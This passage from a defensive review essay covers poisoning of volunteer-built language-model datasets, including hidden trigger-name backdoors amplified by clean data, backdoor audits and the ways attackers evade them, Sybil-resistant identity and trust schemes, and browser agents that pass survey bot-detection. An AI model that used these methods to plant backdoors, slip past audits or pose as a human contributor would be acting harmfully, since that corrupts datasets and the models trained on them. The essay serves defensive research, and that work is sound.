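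Finding 39% of the poison lowers a from 1 to 0.61. With a cap of 10, an attack that needs 50 examples would then take nine people instead of five. That is a worthwhile gain for an automatic check that takes little effort to run, but in a large dataset the check would raise many more false alarms than correct ones. The best filter flagged roughly 1.3% of the honest examples. At the same rates, in a dataset the size of Aya with 50 poisoned pairs, it would flag about 19 of the poisoned pairs and about 2,600 honest ones. Volunteers could read all the flagged pairs, but they might not recognise the 19 that are poisoned.

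Other filters have had mixed results. The loss filter that Wan and colleagues tried also removed honest examples. ProtegoFed's gradient-based filter was far more accurate, but it was tested on data containing much more poison.

Some poison may be impossible to filter out even if the organiser knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. An ordinary contributor would probably find this hard to match because the main results come from training sets made up entirely of poisoned data, as Clarke and colleagues point out.

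### Poison that works only alongside clean data

If a group of examples looks suspicious, an organiser could train a small test model on them and see whether the model misbehaves. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that this test can miss a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so none contained German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

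When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the larger dataset, it still never answered in German, so the longer training did not explain the result.

The effect also appeared with poison that was visible in the text. In 600 examples, the assistant gave Michael outdated names for birds. Training on these alone led the model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael. After adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users, the figure was again 72%.

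Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model learn what triggers the unusual behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the list-continuation task always appears with the name Michael. A model trained only on these examples tends to associate German with the task, and ordinary questions about something else do not elicit German. The clean examples contain the same task without any tendency towards German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

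They describe this with a simple regression model. If P is the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones and s how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one (from 0 to 1), the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

1 / (1 + h/P + h/(b + s·C)).

The constants measure how hard it is for training to associate the behaviour with the trigger (h) and with the task (b). With the researchers' illustrative values, h = 1,500 and b = 50, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean examples are unrelated (s = 0), the share stays at 3%.

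Similar clean data mattered in the experiments, as it does in the formula. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. Replacing half of the lists weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. A community dataset with many examples in the same format as the attacker's could therefore supply the contrast the attacker needs.

Several conditions make the attack harder. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples, so with a cap of 10 per contributor it would take 50 people, even if reviewers approved everything. Hiding a behaviour in number lists also requires the attacker to use the same base model as the developer. The effect weakened again when there was enough clean data that batches averaged less than one poisoned example. In a dataset the size of Aya, 500 poisoned examples would appear only about once in every six batches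 of 64.

Although the experiments also used small models, they show that an organiser cannot establish that examples are safe by judging them one at a time, or even by training on them separately. A more informative test would be to train a model on the suspicious examples together with the rest of the dataset, and compare it with a model trained without them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify where examples came from, so that these cannot act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

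### Auditing the trained model

Auditing the model for bad behaviour after training can catch poison that passed every earlier check. This requires the organiser to train a model on the dataset, ideally before publishing the data.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, present an audit for attacks in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain country whenever someone asks it for a short poem. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the base model in two stages:

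1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their probabilities for the next token differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the second stage.
2. It collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

The researchers tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the target task in 56 of them. Many of the others rarely produced the attacker's content. The audit identified the target task in 45 of the 53 models that produced this content in at least 60% of their answers to that task. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the comparison with the base model, the second stage raised false alarms on 28 of those 30.

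Even ten poisoned examples could visibly affect a model. When the researchers specified which task to examine, the second stage found a new, frequently repeated word or phrase in 15 of the 36 models trained with ten poisoned examples. The training sets were small, but this result supports planning for a poison threshold as low as ten examples.

The audit needs little enough computing time to be practical for a volunteer project. Generating the fine-tuned model's 90 answers took just over two minutes per task on one high-end graphics processor. If the audit finds a suspicious phrase, the organiser can search the dataset for it and see who submitted the examples containing it.

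Its main weakness for a community dataset is that ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's behaviour. The main experiments used clean data from 20 tasks. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the audit identified the right task in eight of them when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight but took about three times as much computation. In the main experiments, a shortlist of ten also caused false alarms on three of eight clean models.

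The list of tasks also has to include the one the attacker chose. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. An organiser could reduce this risk by building the list from the subjects and languages in the dataset. Attackers can also avoid detection by varying their wording. One attack rotated through five names for the same thing, so no single name appeared often enough for the audit to flag it, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

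A backdoor triggered by a rare word needs a different audit, because prompts for ordinary tasks would almost never contain that word. Sun and colleagues also tested an earlier method for reconstructing such triggers from text the model has memorised. It detected the backdoor in two of four models with an explicit trigger, but in none of the 18 models whose trigger was a task.

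## Checking identity and weighing a contributor's record

Caps, bans and reviewers' votes all apply to accounts, so the numbers of attackers calculated so far are numbers of accounts. A single person could control all of them unless registering again is difficult.

### Why testing accounts is not enough

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines how to tell whether two accounts belong to two people when nobody running the system has met them. The accounts can show this directly only by doing something that one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Because this kind of test measures resources, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten people.

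The organiser also has to test everyone simultaneously. If accounts take the test one after another, a single attacker can pass it any number of times by reusing the same resources. A CAPTCHA at sign-up has this weakness. Aya's organisers would have had to test all 2,997 registered users at the same time, and retest them all whenever somebody joined.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If an account needs q vouches, q colluding members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker can get many accounts if members check newcomers separately and at different times. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of five vouches, the attacker can meet 200 separate groups of five, use a different name with each, and get 200 accounts.

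Douceur concludes that if each bad person can run g accounts, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad accounts can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad people. This is nearly exact for small fractions. With ten accounts per attacker, a project that can tolerate 1.5% of accounts being malicious can tolerate about 0.15% of people being malicious. A limit of half of accounts falls to about 9% of people, because among 1,000 people, 91 attackers with ten accounts each would have 910 accounts and the honest people would have 909.

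An authority could check people and give each of them one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could completely eliminate the problem of one person using many identities, but adds that somebody has to check people manually or in person and cancel lost or stolen identities. Many systems implicitly depend on such an authority. For example, a project that signs people in through Google relies on Google to make extra accounts hard to get.

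### The price of an attack

Few volunteer projects can rule out fake accounts, but they can make them expensive. An attack needs about T/(c·a) accounts, so if each one costs p, the attacker pays about

T·p/(c·a).

With T = 50, a cap of 10 and a fifth of the poison passing review, the attack takes 25 accounts and costs $25 at $1 each. The organiser would have to raise the price of an account to $400 to make the attack cost $10,000. Halving either the cap or the acceptance rate doubles the cost of the attack, as does doubling the price of an account.

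Honest people also have to pay a higher price, and there are many more of them than attackers. If Aya had charged $5 to register, its 1,456 recorded annotators would have paid $7,280 in total, while an attacker with 25 accounts would have paid $125. A deposit that the project returns after reviewing someone's work would be fairer, but an attacker whose poison passes review would get it back too. The best checks therefore let an honest person register once with little effort or expense, but make it hard for anyone to register again.

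| Check | What another account costs an attacker | Honest people it excludes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email or single sign-on | very little | people without the chosen service | an address or profile |
| Email from a trusted institution | a second affiliation, or a hacked mail server | most people | employer or university |
| Vouching | fooling or recruiting members | people who know no members | who knows whom |
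| Payment | the fee | people without money or a bank card | payment details |
| Identity document and selfie | a borrowed, bought or stolen identity | people without accepted documents | legal name and face |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | borrowing or buying someone's credential | people no issuer has enrolled | possibly very little to the project |

Even the weakest check in the table excludes some people. Aya at first accepted only Discord accounts, but Singh and colleagues found that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries. They then also accepted Google accounts, which let more people contribute but gave an attacker a second place to get accounts.

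Tournesol, a volunteer platform that collects people's judgements of which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience, chose a much stricter email check. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, explain that its staff keep a list of trusted domains, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Swiss university EPFL, where one person is unlikely to get many addresses. Gmail and personal domains do not qualify. They acknowledge that this shuts out most potential contributors and still cannot rule out fake accounts, since a domain's owner could create them or a hacker could take over the domain.

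Requiring identity documents is a stronger check. CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online studies, requires members of its Connect service to show government identification and match it with a selfie. The company says an attacker could still use stolen identities or compromised accounts, but would find that much harder to do at scale. A volunteer project would find it hard to copy this. Aya had users in 119 countries and would have needed to recognise documents from all of them. It had just one registered user in each of Afghanistan, Kuwait and Tajikistan, and a leak of their documents could have put those people at risk.

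A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show only that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the project. An issuer checks each person once, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning their irises. The holder can then prove cryptographically that they have a credential without revealing who they are. The project receives the same pseudonym whenever that person returns but cannot link it to their activity elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues wanted something like this for Tournesol, but wrote in 2021 that no reliable and scalable version existed. Even a perfect system could not stop people from selling or lending their credentials.

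### AI agents that pass as people

Running 25 accounts by hand is tedious, which used to offer modest protection, but language-model agents that operate a web browser now automate much of the work. According to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), these agents can read instructions, click through consent forms, write open-ended answers and hand control back to a person when they reach a CAPTCHA.

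The best evidence about checks on contributors comes from online surveys, where researchers pay strangers to answer questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to catch machines by getting them to show abilities that people lack.

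How common such agents are is a separate question. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people fail them. Five tests worked well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of them, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The most effective looked for unnatural typing, such as a perfectly even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer.

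Zhang and colleagues then ran the same survey on seven platforms. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, even though Connect checks government identification. Some of the failures were probably real people who pasted text or looked up answers, but a document check at enrolment also cannot show whether the enrolled person, or any person, is answering later.

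Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found fewer agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used a tool that examines each respondent's software environment. It flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and no more than 1% anywhere else. The flagged responses were poor enough to suggest scripted bots rather than language models. In a pilot, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Prolific built the tool and paid for the study. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not released the tool.

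The two studies disagree about the level but agree that MTurk is much worse than its competitors, so enrolment and monitoring probably matter. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent must also build up a believable account history on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour across many studies, which is harder than passing one survey. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but their argument is reasonable. It implies that a dataset project with a simple web form and no such tracking is more exposed than the survey platforms.

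Survey fraud is also done for profit, which limits how far the reassuring results apply to sabotage. In Zhang and colleagues' worst case, an expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never caught (it skipped the one test that would have required breaking browser terms). The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone doing it for money, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need to make a profit. At a similar cost per account, 25 accounts would cost about $156.

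Proving that a contributor is human would not prove they are honest either. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman describes how his team investigated MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. The team showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an aubergine, which is "eggplant" in American English and "brinjal" in Indian English, and 96% used the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that the account holders were all people, so a proof-of-personhood check would have admitted them, even though many were misrepresenting where they lived.

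### Points, scores and a list of suspected trolls

An organiser who cannot establish who contributors are can still record what each account has done. OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for completing tasks and ranked them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues explain that the software held back a significant portion of the points until other users had responded. A reply earned extra points if other users ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if other users marked it as spam. Moderators also had a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received.

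Kilcher and colleagues found the Trollboard effective because users far outnumbered moderators, but they don't report how many saboteurs it exposed. It would have worked best against people who posted many bad messages. Suppose reviewers complain about 2% of honest messages and 30% of poisoned ones. An honest volunteer with 500 messages would collect ten complaints and an attacker with ten messages would collect three, so ranking people by total complaints would make the volunteer look worse. Ranking them by the share of their messages that drew complaints corrects this, but it would place a newcomer with one complaint about two messages above the attacker.

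Aya gave each annotator a quality score, the average of the ratings that other annotators in the same language gave their examples, and showed it on the leaderboard from about halfway through the project. Afterwards people submitted more, and their answers became markedly longer, as the guidelines had asked. A public score can therefore change behaviour quickly, but reviewers could easily see this change, whereas a fluent answer with a hidden trigger would have scored well.

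Contributors can also easily trade high ratings with each other. Suppose an example deserves 2 out of 5 and two honest people rate it accurately. If eight colluding accounts each give it 5, its average is 4.4. Aya's median language had 15 annotators, so a ring of nine accounts, one submitting and eight rating, could have set its own scores there.

### How Tournesol limits what fake accounts can do

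Tournesol now uses a system that deals with mutual support of this kind directly. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe six stages:

1. Calculate how much to trust each account, using verified email addresses and vouches.
2. Turn trust into voting rights on each video.
3. Work out each person's preferences from the pairs of videos they have compared.
4. Put everybody's scores on a common scale.
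5. Combine the scores with a robust rule similar to a median.
6. Convert the results to a scale from −100 to 100 for display.

The first stage is the most relevant to a dataset. An account with a verified address at a trusted domain starts with a trust of 1 and every other account starts with 0. Trust then spreads through vouches. If tᵤ is the trust of account u and kᵤ is the number of accounts that u has vouched for, the trust of account v is

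tᵥ = min{1, startᵥ + 0.8 · Σᵤ tᵤ/(5 + kᵤ)},

where the sum covers everyone who vouched for v. The software applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle.

For example, a verified user who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.8/6, or 0.13. If they vouch for ten friends, each gets 0.053. An unverified newcomer would need vouches from eight verified users, none of whom had vouched for anyone else, to reach full trust. The formula adds 5 to the number of friends so that vouching for another person only slightly reduces the value of earlier vouches. Without the 5, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, and people would be reluctant to vouch for more than one person.

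The total trust a person passes on directly stays below 0.8 of their own, however many accounts they vouch for. The recipients can pass on 0.8 of that, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that, in general, an account's vouches can add at most four times its own trust to the whole system. A malicious verified user with a million fake accounts therefore controls a total trust of at most 5, including their own. An account has no trust if no chain of vouches connects it to a verified user.

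This avoids Douceur's result on vouching by not trying to keep fake accounts out. An attacker can still create any number of them, but they all share a fixed amount of trust.

A dataset organiser could use the same calculation to set contribution caps. Suppose an account with full trust may submit ten examples and others may submit ten times their trust, rounded down. A malicious verified user could vouch for 13 fake accounts that all vouch for each other. Each fake account would have a trust of 0.102, enough for one example, so the attacker could submit 23 examples instead of ten. An attack that needs 50 examples would take three such attackers instead of five. Lowering the 0.8 would reduce the attacker's gain but also make vouches worth less to honest newcomers.

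In its second stage, Solidago allows accounts with little or no trust some extra voting rights on each video, totaling 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. If 20 fully trusted people have rated a video, the allowance is 4 votes. Ten untrusted accounts would get 0.4 of a vote each and a thousand would get 0.004 each, but either group would hold 4 of the 24 votes in total. The combining rule in the fifth stage also limits an account with one full vote to moving a video's final score by at most about 10 points on the 200-point scale, if everyone else's voting rights stay the same.

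Such an allowance is sensible for ratings, where attackers need to outweigh honest people, but it would be dangerous for submitted examples. A tenth of Aya would be 20,000 examples, which is 400 times the 50 that a simple backdoor might need.

Hoang and colleagues tested the whole system on artificial users, some of whom always rated against the majority's taste. With the most cautious settings, the final scores stayed positively correlated with the true ones even when most users were untrustworthy. Looser settings were more accurate when most users were honest. However, the researchers made the defence's task easier by assuming that every verified user was trustworthy and that attackers received vouches only from each other, which gives those attackers a trust of zero under the formula. The simulation therefore left out the two most worrying cases, an attacker with a university address and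 an honest member tricked into vouching for an attacker.

Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. When the paper appeared, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. This deployment shows that volunteers will accept the system and that it runs on a modest server, but Hoang and colleagues report no measurements of an attack on it.

### Using a record to weight examples

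*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) uses a contributor's record during training. It scores each example on how recent it is, how well its gradient agrees with others (a version of Krum), whether anyone has verified the data, and the contributor's reputation. The model then trains on the 70% of examples with the highest combined scores.

In the main experiment, a small network learned to classify 178 wines after the researchers had mislabeled 30% of the examples. Its error rate was 26.0% when it trained on all the examples, 12.4% with the Krum score alone, and 4.6% with verification and reputation added. But the researchers simulated the verification and reputation scores, making them high for most good examples and low for most bad ones.

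The results changed when some attackers could fake good credentials. In that test, Krum alone, which ignores credentials, had an error of 9.3%, while the recommended way of combining the scores had an error of 20.5%. In a separate sweep, with scores simply multiplied together, verification and reputation helped only if their correlation with true quality was above about 0.5. A cautious version of ANML, which ignores the records if they disagree with the gradients, matched Krum's 9.3%. That safeguard needs enough bad data to disturb the overall correlation, and fifty poisoned examples in a dataset the size of Aya would have almost no effect on it.

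A second experiment gives a better reason to keep records. Ten simulated contributors, four of them malicious, supplied images of digits. When the wrong labels were hard to spot, filtering individual examples reduced the error by 17%, while judging each contributor on all their examples together reduced it by 88%. Several examples that each look only slightly suspicious can together be strong evidence against the account that submitted them. A cap of ten examples per account limits this evidence, and an attacker can reduce it further by spreading examples across more accounts.

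Zahn and colleagues tested only small classifiers, with at most 32,561 examples, and did not test backdoors.

### How attackers get round a good record

An attacker can earn a good record first and misuse it later. In a well-known software case, an account called Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021 to xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the tool's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attackers access to many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the following month after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower.

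No reputation system based on past work would have singled out Jia Tan, who had more than two years of good contributions. Building a good record before attacking takes less work with a dataset. If accounts had to submit 20 acceptable examples before the project used any of them, an attacker with 25 accounts would need 500 honest examples, which a language model could write in an afternoon. The average OpenAssistant volunteer contributed 11 messages, too few to meet that requirement.

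A contributor's record also leaves out any violations that reviewers didn't notice. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them with 712,930 submissions to studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of these for payment, compared with 99.7% of the rest. They approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions where the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. A worker's approval rate would therefore not have shown who was breaking the rules. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers in free-text crowd work had seen responses written by a language model, but only 39% of those 44 had rejected the submissions.

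An attacker can easily abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one. The usual remedy is to distrust new accounts, which is hard on honest newcomers. To avoid shutting out beginners, ANML suggests giving everyone a minimum reputation of 0.4 for their first ten contributions. In a project that caps each account at ten contributions, that minimum would always apply to every account, including any replacements an attacker opened.

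Attackers can also buy someone else's record. Litman found Facebook posts where people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts. A high approval rating raises the price of an account, but it also helps buyers identify which accounts are worth having. According to Retraction Watch, Gordon and colleagues recruited people with high approval ratings. If they also required high ratings on MTurk, the requirement did not keep the bots out.

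Groups can build up records together too. Hoang and colleagues cite reports that coordinated groups had infiltrated Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users rate each other's corrections to posts. They also cite a study which found that the approval process was too slow to reduce the spread of misinformation effectively. Requiring broad agreement before accepting something makes manipulation harder but causes delays, which are less of a problem for a dataset than for a social network.

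### What reputation is still good for

Defenders of reputation systems can reply that a system attackers can cheat is still useful, because it makes them spend time on honest work and helps moderators remove damage quickly. The first benefit is shrinking as language models make honest-looking work easier to produce, although an attacker would still have to wait months if accounts had to reach a minimum age.

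The second benefit has better support. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them would have cut the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. An organiser who finds one poisoned example can likewise check everything else from that account, and from accounts that vouched for it or rated it unusually highly. This works only if somebody finds the first example and the organiser acts before release, because deleting an example from the project's own copy does not remove it from the copies developers have already downloaded.

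A contributor's record is more useful for deciding what to re-examine than for deciding whom to trust. A long, spotless history like Jia Tan's is a poor reason to let an account skip review or exceed its cap.

The evidence behind the different schemes varies a good deal. The table puts the strongest first.

| Scheme | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trust limits like Solidago's | proof, plus use since 2023 without a measured attack | fake accounts share a fixed total of trust, provided verified accounts belong to different people |
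| Enrolment checks and monitoring by survey platforms | field data | far fewer suspicious responses than on MTurk, though the platforms differ in other ways too |
| Tracing bad work back to accounts | field data on AI use, plus simulation | a few accounts can be responsible for most of it |
| OpenAssistant's Trollboard and Aya's score | use in real projects, with no measured effect on saboteurs | moderators find such lists helpful, and scores change what people submit |
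| Weighting examples by reputation, as in ANML | simulation | large gains if the records are accurate, and harm if attackers fake them |
| Fees and personhood credentials | arithmetic and design arguments | no test on a community dataset |

Solidago's proof comes first because it holds for any number of fake accounts and any pattern of vouching. It covers only how trust spreads, so somebody still has to decide which accounts start with a trust of 1. Tournesol decides this using a list of email domains that its staff maintain by hand.
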